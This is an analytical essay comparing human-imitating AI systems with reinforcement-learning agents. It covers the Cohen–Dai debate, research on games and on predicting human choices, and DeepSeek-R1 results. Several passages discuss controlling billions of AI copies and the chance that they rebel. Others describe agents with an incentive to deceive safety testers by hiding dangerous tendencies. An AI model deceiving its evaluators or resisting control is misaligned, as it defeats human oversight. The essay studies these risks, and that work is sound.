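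This might work as long as the copies behave like people who trust the messages. But Cohen also expected an accurate imitation to suspect that it was running on a computer whenever the same evidence would make the real household suspect it. People who discovered that the dinners they were working for weren't real might stop working.

A commenter on Cohen's post thought the copies would soon become a clique hostile to real people, because groups that gain power often turn against others. Cohen replied to such worries that societies have already solved the problem of keeping control over large numbers of people. But real populations are easier to control partly because their members disagree. Copies of one household share its opinions and grievances, so an argument that persuades one of them to rebel may persuade them all. Having copies of many households watch each other would reduce this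 risk.

Scale makes supervision harder too. With one manager for every ten workers, seven billion copies would need nine layers of managers, with seven managers in the top layer. The operators could record everything the copies did, but they would have to rely on other copies to read nearly all of it.

If control works, it gives the operators enormous power, which might corrupt them, as Dai feared. Cohen's historical argument doesn't address this concern, since many governments that kept control of large populations were cruel. Human soldiers and officials sometimes refuse an order, which limits what a ruler can do. An accurate copy of a decent person should refuse too, but the operators could delete it, hide the facts that led it to refuse, or record a more obedient household. Someone outside the team would need to be able to check what it was doing, and Cohen's plan didn't give anyone that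 role.

The copies might also deserve protection. Cohen was very uncertain about consciousness, but he said that any conscious beings inside an accurate imitation would think they were real people, at least while their observations looked normal. He thought careful design of the recordings could keep them from experiencing imprisonment. But a copy's contentment might not show that it is treated well, because it could feel rested and remember a weekend that never happened, even though it has done nothing but work since it started running.

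If copies have experiences, punishing them to maintain control is wrong for the same reason as punishing a person that way. Seven billion copies would be about as many as the people they were supposed to protect, and running them faster would multiply any suffering. Even if we don't know whether imitations are conscious, this is a large risk to take for a workforce that might be unnecessary.

### If developers agree not to build agents

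Cohen didn't expect imitators to win by speed alone. He ended his post by saying that somebody would still have to convince every serious AI laboratory that running a superhuman agent was "unconscionably dangerous" and that they should stick to imitating humans. He considered this neither trivial nor hopeless.

An agreement of this kind could make up for the extra computing power an imitator needs. When the two teams in the example have equal computing power and the agent needs only a coarse model of people, the agent is dangerous six months before the imitator is ready. Delaying agents by more than six months would let the imitator arrive first. The agreement might also reduce the number of copies of the imitator needed, since enforcing a ban could mean watching large data centers instead of every person on Earth.

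Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They preferred a ban to a safety test because an agent with an incentive to deceive people is unlikely to reveal its dangerous tendencies when they test it.

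Cohen and Hutter also think it is necessary to restrict the spread of such agents. They warn against letting that effort stall because regulators have combined it with overly burdensome rules for safer systems. Exempting imitators would give companies something useful to build and might make them less opposed to the ban.

The exemption would be hard to write. Most companies' language models already combine imitation with reinforcement learning, so regulators would have to decide how much planning to allow. They would also have to check what a system imitates, because a company could get around the ban by secretly training a forbidden agent and distilling it into an imitator.

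Dai thought that once dangerous systems were available, waiting for safe ones could seem extremely harmful, because billions of people might die in the meantime. Even preparing to wait would use up political and diplomatic capital, and the institutions needed to coordinate the world could themselves be dangerous. He expected waiting to be politically impossible unless people were convinced that making AI safe was very hard, and he saw producing evidence of that difficulty as one of the main purposes of technical safety research. Cohen agreed that policy specialists should prepare the world to wait, whatever happened to his own proposal.

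Imitators' ability to compete with agents would still matter under a ban, though less than in an open race. If imitators could do most of what people want from agents, people would lose little by waiting, and few developers would have much reason to cheat. But the ban would have to last for years, and many companies and governments would gain a lot by breaking it if imitators could do only a small part of what people want.

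## How much detail about people do tasks need, and how much can AI supply?

Researchers can test parts of Dai's argument. If he is right, an agent can do many jobs while knowing little about people, and an imitator doing the same jobs puts much of its effort into human habits that don't matter to the work. Board games are a convenient test because researchers can train both kinds of system on the same game and see which wins.

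### Go and chess

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind that learned entirely by playing against itself. The program begins with random moves. Before each move, its neural network guides a search through possible continuations, and the search usually finds a stronger move than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game, which makes later searches stronger.

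The team also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves, then tested both networks on professional games. The human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days of training. But the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours. A larger self-taught network, trained for 40 days, matched 51.3% of the moves and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that used the same algorithm but also drew on human games.

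Go fits Dai's claim that many tasks need little knowledge of people, since the stronger player had no model of people. But a network that had never seen a human game predicted about 90% as many of the professionals' moves as a network trained to predict them. This supports Cohen's reply that the task determines most of what people do, at least for professional Go players.

The agent also took a lot of computing power to train. It played 4.9 million games in three days, with about 0.4 seconds of search per move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that comes to more than twelve years of search, which DeepMind must have spread over many machines. The imitator needed only games that people had already played. Silver and colleagues remark that learning from self-play took just a few more hours than learning from human games, but they are comparing elapsed time, not computing power. The imitator lost because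 it played worse, and the experiment gives no evidence that it took more computing power to train.

Ordinary chess players stray further from what the game requires. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that existing chess engines, including an open-source relative of AlphaGo Zero, predicted human moves poorly. The researchers retrained that kind of engine on human games to create Maia, which predicted human moves much more accurately and could be tuned to a particular skill level. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate versions for different skill levels with a single model that takes both players' ratings as input.

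Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced the third generation in *Chessformer* and compared it with earlier imitators on 884,049 positions from fast online games.

| Model | Parameters | Sees earlier moves | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (version closest to the player's rating) | 92 million | no | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | no | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | yes | 53.7% |
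| Allie, with search | 355 million | yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | yes | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | yes | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | yes | 57.1% |

The small version of Maia-3 beats much larger models, and a version with nearly 16 times as many parameters scores only 1.7 points higher. Most of what can currently be predicted about these players takes little capacity, but each further improvement takes much more. If other tasks are similar, the overhead Dai describes would be modest for a rough imitation and large for a near-perfect one.

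A score of 57% is better than it sounds. People's choices are partly random, so even the best possible imitator would score below 100%, though nobody knows exactly how far below. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that amateur chess players don't always choose the same move when they meet the same position again.

Recent gains in predicting human moves have come partly from information that an engine doesn't need. An engine can choose a good move from the current position alone, but people form plans and run short of time, so their earlier moves and their clocks help to predict what they'll do. In *Otter* (2026), a model given only the position matched 47.61% of human moves, while a version also given the clock and the history of the game matched 55.23%.

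*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes another imitator that uses the clock. It beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when the player was almost out of time. Scrambling its time information removed 4.3 of those points. Maia-3's training excluded positions with under 30 seconds on the clock, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but the time-aware model was also ahead on the kinds of positions that Maia-3 did train on.

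This is good evidence for Dai's second premise, that an imitator's training scores it on things the task doesn't require. Players commonly and predictably panic in the last ten seconds, but an engine doesn't need to imitate this to play well.

The habits of individual players seem to matter less. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a computer can identify a player from just a few games, but a style can be recognizable without changing many moves. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), fine-tuning Maia-2 on the games of particular strong players raised mean accuracy by only 0.5%. *Learning to Imitate with Less* reports a similarly small gain from ordinary fine-tuning on a few games, though its own method, which starts from the profiles of well-documented players, did considerably better.

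Monroe and colleagues also put their design into Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learns from self-play. The engine gained over 100 Elo points, enough to raise its expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 64%, and it won tournaments against Stockfish, long the leading engine. A design that improves imitation of people can therefore improve agents too, in which case it won't help imitators catch up.

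### Games with other people

Much of the work people want from AI involves other people, and self-play, in which agents train with copies of themselves, prepares them poorly for it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) studied a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and must serve soup without getting in each other's way. Agents trained through self-play did very well with their copies, but when paired with a model of a human player, they did significantly worse than agents designed to work with that model. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though it was weaker.

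The human model in this experiment was simple. It only had to be good enough to teach an agent to adapt, and Carroll and colleagues found that the gains came from adapting. By contrast, an agent that planned its moves against a human model benefited only when it had the exact model of its partner. How much an agent needs to know about people may therefore depend on how it uses that knowledge.

Later researchers asked whether they could train an agent without any human data. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which trains a varied pool of partners by self-play and then trains an agent to work with all of them. The agent never trains with a person, but its partners' habits vary enough that it learns to adjust.

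*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes how an agent can fail when its training partners all behave alike. In one simulated kitchen, tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so every partner in the pool learns to make onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may start a tomato soup anyway, and the agent then ruins it. The paper's remedy is to add partners with many different preferences, even ones that lower the score. In this example, the only detail about people that training has to supply is that some of them might want tomato soup.

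*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent called CoMeDi with partners that followed deliberately different conventions. In one kitchen, people scored higher with CoMeDi than the 3.25 they averaged with an expert human partner. The result was only just statistically significant and came from a single small kitchen, but it suggests that an agent can sometimes replace knowledge of people with experience of many kinds of partner.

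Diplomacy needs much more detail about people. Seven players move armies around a map of Europe, and nobody can get far without help. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves. An agent trained purely by self-play can develop conventions that no human follows. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) concluded that self-play alone isn't enough in games that involve cooperation with humans.

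They built on a method from *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), which starts with an imitator trained on human games. On each turn, the imitator proposes up to 30 likely actions for every player, and a search looks for good choices among them, with a penalty for departing from the imitator's probabilities. With a fairly strong penalty, the system predicted human moves in 226 test games as accurately as the imitator did, and it scored much higher against the imitator than an equally strong player would. With a penalty a hundred times weaker, it was at least as strong as search without a penalty and matched human play far better.

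Bakhtin and colleagues added self-play to this method to train an agent named Diplodocus. They entered two versions of it in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Both versions had a higher average score than every other player who played more than two games, and they placed first and third in the Elo ratings.

Diplomacy therefore fits Cohen's account of the race better than Go does. The agent's builders trained an imitator first, then did further work to make it win. But the imitator only had to model moves on a map, so the agent didn't need a person's tone, memories or way of speaking. The same builders ended up with both systems, and the agent was stronger.

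### Passing as a person

These games show how much an agent needs to know about people, but not how much an imitator can learn about them outside a game. The Turing test is the best-known test of that, but also the least informative. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decide which was the person. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, and Llama 3.1 56% of the time with the same instructions. They picked GPT-4o, a baseline system, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

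A perfect imitator would be judged human 50% of the time, because judges couldn't tell it from the person. GPT-4.5 was judged human 73% of the time, so judges could evidently detect a difference between it and people, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. They would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed every guess. GPT-4.5 matched the judges' idea of how people chat, which differs from how people do chat. Five minutes of small talk also reveals little about how someone would run a project or handle a crisis.

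### Predicting people in general

Opinion surveys give a stricter test, because researchers can compare predicted percentages with real ones. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a model small enough to run on a laptop with two leading commercial models, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. On familiar kinds of opinion survey, all three were off by about 6%, meaning that about 6% of respondents would have to change their answers to match the prediction. On new questions, the error was 4.7% for the small model, 3.7% for Opus 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. These are good results for predicting a population.

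Predictions about unfamiliar material can be much less accurate. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. On average, the models' mean answer differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues note that asking about ten people would give a similarly accurate estimate.

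The broadest attempt to predict people's choices is Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. The training scored only the model's predictions of the participants' choices, not of the instructions or the events of the experiment, much as Cohen's imitator would predict only what the household does.

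For participants whose data the team had kept out of training, Centaur's average log loss (using natural logarithms) was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists designed for the particular experiments. Centaur gave a probability of roughly 64% to what the person did, while Llama gave roughly 56%. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them.

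Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from anything in its training data. One replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, another offered three options where the closest training experiments had offered two, and a third used logic questions modeled on a law-school entrance test. Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama in all three, with log losses of 0.51 against 0.63, 0.42 against 0.62, and 1.65 against 1.92. But it was bad at predicting an artificial player, as human observers are. In a set of simple economic games, it predicted people's choices correctly 64% of the time and an algorithm's only 35% of the time.

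Adding this detail about people took little compute. Binz and colleagues left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained new ones amounting to 0.15% of the total, which took about five days on one chip. Training Llama itself took vastly more compute, but developers now usually build agents on language models too, so both imitators and agents would need that training. Dai expected accurate imitation to need a large effort aimed specifically at people. For choices in psychology experiments, training to predict text turned out to have already supplied most of what was needed.

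Some outside experts were impressed. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur was the first model able to do all of these types of task. Others objected that it doesn't explain anything. *Centaur: A model without a theory* describes the collection of experiments as valuable but doesn't accept that good predictions amount to a theory of the mind. An imitator doesn't need a theory, so this objection matters more to psychologists than to Cohen.

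A more serious criticism for him, reported by Science (2025), is that Centaur can recall an excessive number of digits and respond with superhuman reaction times. Log loss can miss errors like these because it is a poor guide to what a model will do when it acts for itself. Binz and colleagues let Centaur act for itself in three experiments, and in one it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. That is reassuring about those three experiments, but Centaur's digit recall suggests that others would have turned out differently.

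### Predicting one person

Predicting a particular person is much harder, and researchers have often overstated how well they can do it. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults, who each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours and answered surveys. The team gave this material to a language model, asked it to answer other questions as each participant would, and compared its answers with the participant's own. The participants answered those questions again two weeks later.

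The first version of the study reported that the simulations were 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. Park and colleagues have since revised it, using Claude Opus 5.5 for the main simulations. The table gives the new results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
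| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts such as age and party | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation is now about 92% as accurate as the people themselves. Giving the most common answer to every question, which takes no knowledge of any individual, is already 75% as accurate. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency a simulation closes. The best one closes about two-thirds of it, while one that uses only demographic facts closes almost none of it.

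Interview and survey data did not help the model predict how participants would play five economic games for real money. Its average error was 0.27 when it knew only demographic facts and 0.29 when it had the interview and surveys. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. Simulated players were too rational, and neither richer data nor fine-tuning fixed this.

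Other researchers call such simulations "digital twins". The largest public set, Twin-2K-500, has answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and preferences. Its twins predict held-out answers with 71.7% accuracy, which is 87.7% of the rate at which people give the same answers when asked again, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). Peng and colleagues tested these twins on new questions in 19 studies with 1,784 of the same people.

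| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here means one minus the average error, with error measured as a share of the answer scale. The correlation is calculated across people for each question, so it measures how well the twins reflect differences between people. Giving the twins more than 500 of a person's answers improved accuracy by 0.014 over giving them no information about the person, and the improvement over giving them 14 demographic facts wasn't statistically significant. The correlation rose to 0.20, which is still weak.

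*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains why a twin can score well while capturing so little about the person. The paper divides each answer into the average answer to the question and the person's deviation from it. Suppose people rate their liking for jazz at 60 out of 100 on average, and one woman rates hers at 90. A twin that predicts 60 for everybody will have a small average error if most people are near 60, but it misses the 30 points that distinguish her from the average. In all four of the paper's data sets, predicting the average beat the language model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. The model's predictions accounted for 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in people's deviations.

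Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61% of the variation in people's deviations is stable rather than random, so a model could in principle predict it. Their estimate uses Twin-2K-500, where participants answered some of the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Nearly all of the stable variation is specific to the question, such as liking jazz but disliking cilantro, and only a small part comes from some people giving higher answers in general. The language model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, so current methods still miss a great deal about people that could be learned.

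These findings seem to conflict with the good results of Park and colleagues. The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference. The General Social Survey asks mainly about politics, religion and social attitudes, and someone's views on one of these subjects reveal a lot about her views on the others. The type of question also mattered in Ahn and colleagues' data, where the model recovered roughly a quarter of the stable question-specific variation on ten questions about support for government policies, but less than 1% on 29 other questions. The economic games are also consistent with this explanation, since an interview about someone's life contains little about how she would split money with a stranger.

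Better models haven't solved the problem so far. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1 on this measure. A basic statistical method that also learned from other participants' answers to the same question explained two to three times as much of the variation as the language model did, which suggests that the descriptions contain useful information the model missed. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a test of whether models can infer someone's personality from her writing, likewise found that low average error often hid predictions close to the population average.

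Cohen's plan may be less exposed to this weakness than the twins are, because his system would use recordings of people doing the tasks, while a twin is based on a description of someone. The nearest equivalent in Ahn and colleagues' data is a participant's earlier answer to the same question, which recovered 58% of the stable question-specific variation. If the shop wants to imitate a clerk's decisions about refunds, it should therefore record those decisions rather than rely on a long interview about his life. But a household that spends a few months at a computer can't record every task its copies will face. For a new kind of task, the system, like the twins, would have only general information about the people it imitates.

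A customer might not mind if the imitator behaved like a typical clerk instead of the particular clerk it imitates. The difference could matter a lot for safety, because an imitator that acts like the average person whenever it is unsure would lose whatever traits made Cohen's household worth selecting.

### Does reinforcement learning make models less like people?

The models that do best as agents may be getting worse at predicting people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) assembled a collection of psychology experiments with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people, and compared base models with their post-trained versions in three open model families. The base model predicted people better in almost every direct comparison.

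The differences were small but consistent. Training a model to follow instructions worsened its predictions by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and training it to reason worsened them by 0.14. Post-training also made the model's first choice match people less often. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because it wouldn't change how often the first choice matched.

The gap has also grown. In Alibaba's Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 for instruction-trained models in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. Newer base models predicted people better than older ones, but further training undid more of the improvement. The loss was greatest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's rules of thumb and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

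This study can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because post-training usually includes some imitation too. The training objective probably matters more than the training method. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), researchers gave a model problems in which people had chosen between two gambles, and rewarded it for predicting what they chose (in one problem, about 71% took the second gamble). The model's predictions improved steadily and ended up about as accurate as those of models trained by two other methods. Reinforcement learning can evidently teach a model about people if it rewards the model for predicting them.

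Fine-tuning on human data doesn't always make a model better at predicting people. Centaur predicted people better than its base model did, even in experiments of a kind it hadn't trained on, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations in the new collection. But when Ahn and colleagues examined two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on survey answers, both were worse at predicting individuals than before fine-tuning. In one, the spread of answers had become much more realistic, rising from 63% to 93% of the human spread, even though the model was worse at predicting which person would give which answer.

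## Does imitating human text keep up with reinforcement learning?

In their 2019 exchange, Cohen and Dai both assumed that an imitator would copy particular people. They didn't anticipate that a system could become competent at a very wide range of work by predicting text from millions of people, without fully modeling any of them.

The base model DeepSeek-V3-Base shows how capable a model can become through prediction alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and electronic books. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its reasoning models, reports that the base model scores 87.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects, from physics to law. R1, which DeepSeek made from the same base model with a great deal of reinforcement learning, scores 90.8%.

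This supports Cohen's view that prediction can produce broad competence with a reasonable amount of compute. Dai said an imitator has to model people in full detail whatever the task, but language models pass difficult exams while modeling the writer only roughly. The result supports Dai on safety, because he was talking about imitations accurate enough to be as safe as a person, and a base model doesn't imitate anyone in particular. Language models still predict individuals poorly, so they lack the accuracy he expected to require a lot of compute.

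### The same model before and after reinforcement learning

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the base model, with no human demonstrations in between. This allows an unusually clean comparison between imitation and RL.

The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program checks whether each final answer is correct. Leaving aside a separate reward for laying out the answer properly, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The training then scores each answer against the others in its group:

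score = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal, so the group provides no training signal about how to solve the problem.

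This kind of training therefore depends on the base model succeeding occasionally. If it solves a problem in 1% of attempts, about 15% of the groups will contain a correct answer, but if it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 600 will. DeepSeek found that two smaller models it tried early on gained little from RL.

The table shows the scores before and after, in percent. R1 was trained like R1-Zero but had further training that included some imitation, so R1-Zero is the better test of what RL adds.

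| Test | Base model | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of 57 subjects (MMLU) | 87.1 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| A harder version (MMLU-Pro) | 64.4 | 68.9 | 84.0 |
| Following explicit instructions (IFEval) | 58.6 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| High-school mathematics contest (AIME 2024) | 15.6 | 77.9 | 79.8 |

Reinforcement learning hardly changed the model's general knowledge, but it raised the model's score on the mathematics contest fivefold. The model learned to write much longer answers and to check its work as it went. Words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

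Some of the improvement probably came from learning to answer in the required form, since base models often give badly formatted or nonsensical replies to a bare question. R1-Zero got worse at following instructions, which its training didn't reward, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same line of reasoning. When DeepSeek tested a reward for sticking to one language on a smaller model, the text became more readable, but the model did slightly worse at coding. This is a small example of what Dai expected, that making a system write more like a person would reduce its performance.

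RL added little to the amount of text the model had already processed. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Even if every answer had been as long as permitted, they would total about 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the number in pre-training. Writing a token takes more computation than reading one, so RL's share of the computation would be higher. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost of this stage at about $202,000, assuming chips rent for $2 an hour.

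These proportions fit Cohen's guess that a good predictor of people would need little further training to become a dangerous agent, though doing well in mathematics contests is far from being able to take over the world. If he was right, a careful team would have little time to use its imitators.

### Learning by copying an agent

DeepSeek also compared RL with imitation on a smaller model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy with RL for more than 10,000 steps. It trained another, without RL, to predict about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1 and its other models. About 600,000 of these were worked solutions to reasoning problems, which DeepSeek included only if they reached the right answer.

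| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Imitation of R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The model trained by imitation scored higher than the one trained by RL on every test. DeepSeek concluded that a small model trained by RL may need enormous computing power and still not match one trained to imitate a stronger model. Even an imitator with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on the AIME math exam, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, a leading general model of 2024.

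Prediction is evidently an efficient way to learn difficult reasoning from a good demonstrator. But the demonstrator here, R1, was an agent, and someone had to train it by trial and error before anyone could copy it. The 32-billion-parameter copy scored a little below R1's 79.8% on AIME, which fits the old objection that an imitator is limited by its source.

Cohen and Hutter's argument for safety doesn't apply to the copy either, because R1 isn't a person. If R1 had learned to deceive whoever was checking its answers, an accurate copy would deceive them too.

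DeepSeek doubted that human demonstrations would have worked as well, because people's written solutions often leave out the steps where they reflect and check. Models that copied a strong AI system's solutions consistently did better than models trained on human ones. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that text exposes only the surface of thought. However, the comparison doesn't show what a model could learn from people who wrote down their false starts too. Cohen's household could be asked to do that, but they would need a long time to produce 600,000 solutions.

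### One attempt or many

A base model that scores badly on its first attempt may still be able to solve most of the problems. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt has probability p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 3% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After RL, it has an 80% chance on seven of them but can no longer solve the other three.

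| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 56% |
| 10 | 26% | 70% |
| 40 | 70% | 70% |
| 100 | 95% | 70% |

The RL-trained model is far better with one attempt per problem. The base model catches up at about 40 attempts and then overtakes it, because it still has a small chance of solving every problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models they were trained from did better when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters beat its RL-trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

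Yue and colleagues also found that during RL training, the share of training problems a model solved on one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The base model could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that the RL-trained model could. They concluded that current RL makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already has, but doesn't teach it new kinds of reasoning.

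Allowing many attempts can make a model look more capable than it is. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would have a 63% chance of including the right answer to any given problem. The team therefore read the reasoning behind some of the rarest successes. In an easier set of school problems, the base model had solved 25 with a success rate below 5%, and 24 of those had at least one sound solution. In AIME, five out of six did, and one more was too unclear to judge. Programming problems are harder to solve by luck, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests, and they showed the same pattern.

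Yue and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a model trained to imitate R1. It scored well above its base model at every number of attempts, so imitating a stronger system had added abilities that RL on the same base model had not.

### Can more reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result. *ProRL* (2025), a paper from the chip company Nvidia, reports that it does. The researchers trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instructions. They kept the training stable by penalizing the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself, which they periodically updated. The final model solved some problems that the starting model failed however many times it tried, and it gained most on tasks where the starting model was weakest.

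RL can plausibly build new abilities this way. A model that learns to solve easier puzzles may start to solve harder ones occasionally, and training can then reinforce those successes. But *ProRL* started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1. The experiment shows that an imitator of an agent can learn more from RL, and is weaker evidence about what a model trained only on human text can do.

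Researchers were still debating this in 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sides with *ProRL*, arguing that RL can go beyond the base model if the training follows a suitable curriculum. The two positions are compatible if short training on one kind of problem mostly sharpens existing skills, while longer and better-planned training adds new ones.

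To compete by making a hundred attempts, an imitator also needs a way to pick out a good one. A program that checks proofs lets a mathematician discard 99 bad ones, but the furniture shop can't send a customer a hundred letters to see which one satisfies her. Taking the most common answer is an alternative, but it fails when most attempts are wrong. With 64 attempts, it raised GPT-4o's score on AIME only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

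A checker can also bring back some of the dangers of an agent. If the shop generates a hundred letters and sends the one with the highest predicted profit, it may send a false promise that the clerk would almost never make. The more letters it generates, the more likely this becomes.

### Getting more out of a base model

If RL mostly makes good answers more likely, we may be able to find those answers without RL. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get better answers from a model using only its own probabilities, with no further training, reward or checker.

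Their method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. This favors answers that already have a high probability under the model. They found that α = 4 worked best.

A simpler method, low-temperature sampling, applies the power to one token at a time. The difference matters when a likely first step leads to many answers that are each unlikely. Suppose a model can begin in two ways. Opening A leads to one complete answer, which has a probability of 40%. Opening B leads to three, each with a probability of 20%. Ordinary sampling picks opening A 40% of the time. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling picks it only 16% of the time, because opening B is more likely as a first step. Applying the power to complete answers picks opening A 84% of the time, because it leads to the most likely answer.

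Nobody can list every possible answer to a mathematics problem, so Karan and Du approximate this by revision:

1. The model writes a block of text.
2. The program picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the two versions, using their probabilities and a correction for how likely the model was to propose each. It always accepts the new version if this comparison favors it, and otherwise accepts it only some of the time.
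4. After several revisions, the model adds the next block, and the process repeats.

The comparison with RL used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. The RL version had been trained on mathematics problems from the same collection as the first test.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
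| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Revision by probability | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On mathematics, revision closed 87% of the gap between ordinary sampling and RL. Lowering the temperature alone closed two-thirds of it, which means much of RL's apparent gain came from making the model less random. On programming, which wasn't part of the RL training, revision did better than RL.

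Karan and Du report a much larger win on programming with another model, Phi-3.5-mini, but this is little evidence about RL in general because RL had made that model worse, lowering its score from 21.3% to 13.4%. It also wasn't a base model, since its makers had already trained it to follow instructions.

Revision also uses a lot of compute. For answers that averaged 679 tokens, it generated nearly nine times as many tokens as writing each answer once. With the same settings, the multiple grows in proportion to length. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning on a set of contest problems, and at that length the multiple would be about 114. A company that answers millions of questions a day would soon find RL cheaper, because it pays for the training only once.

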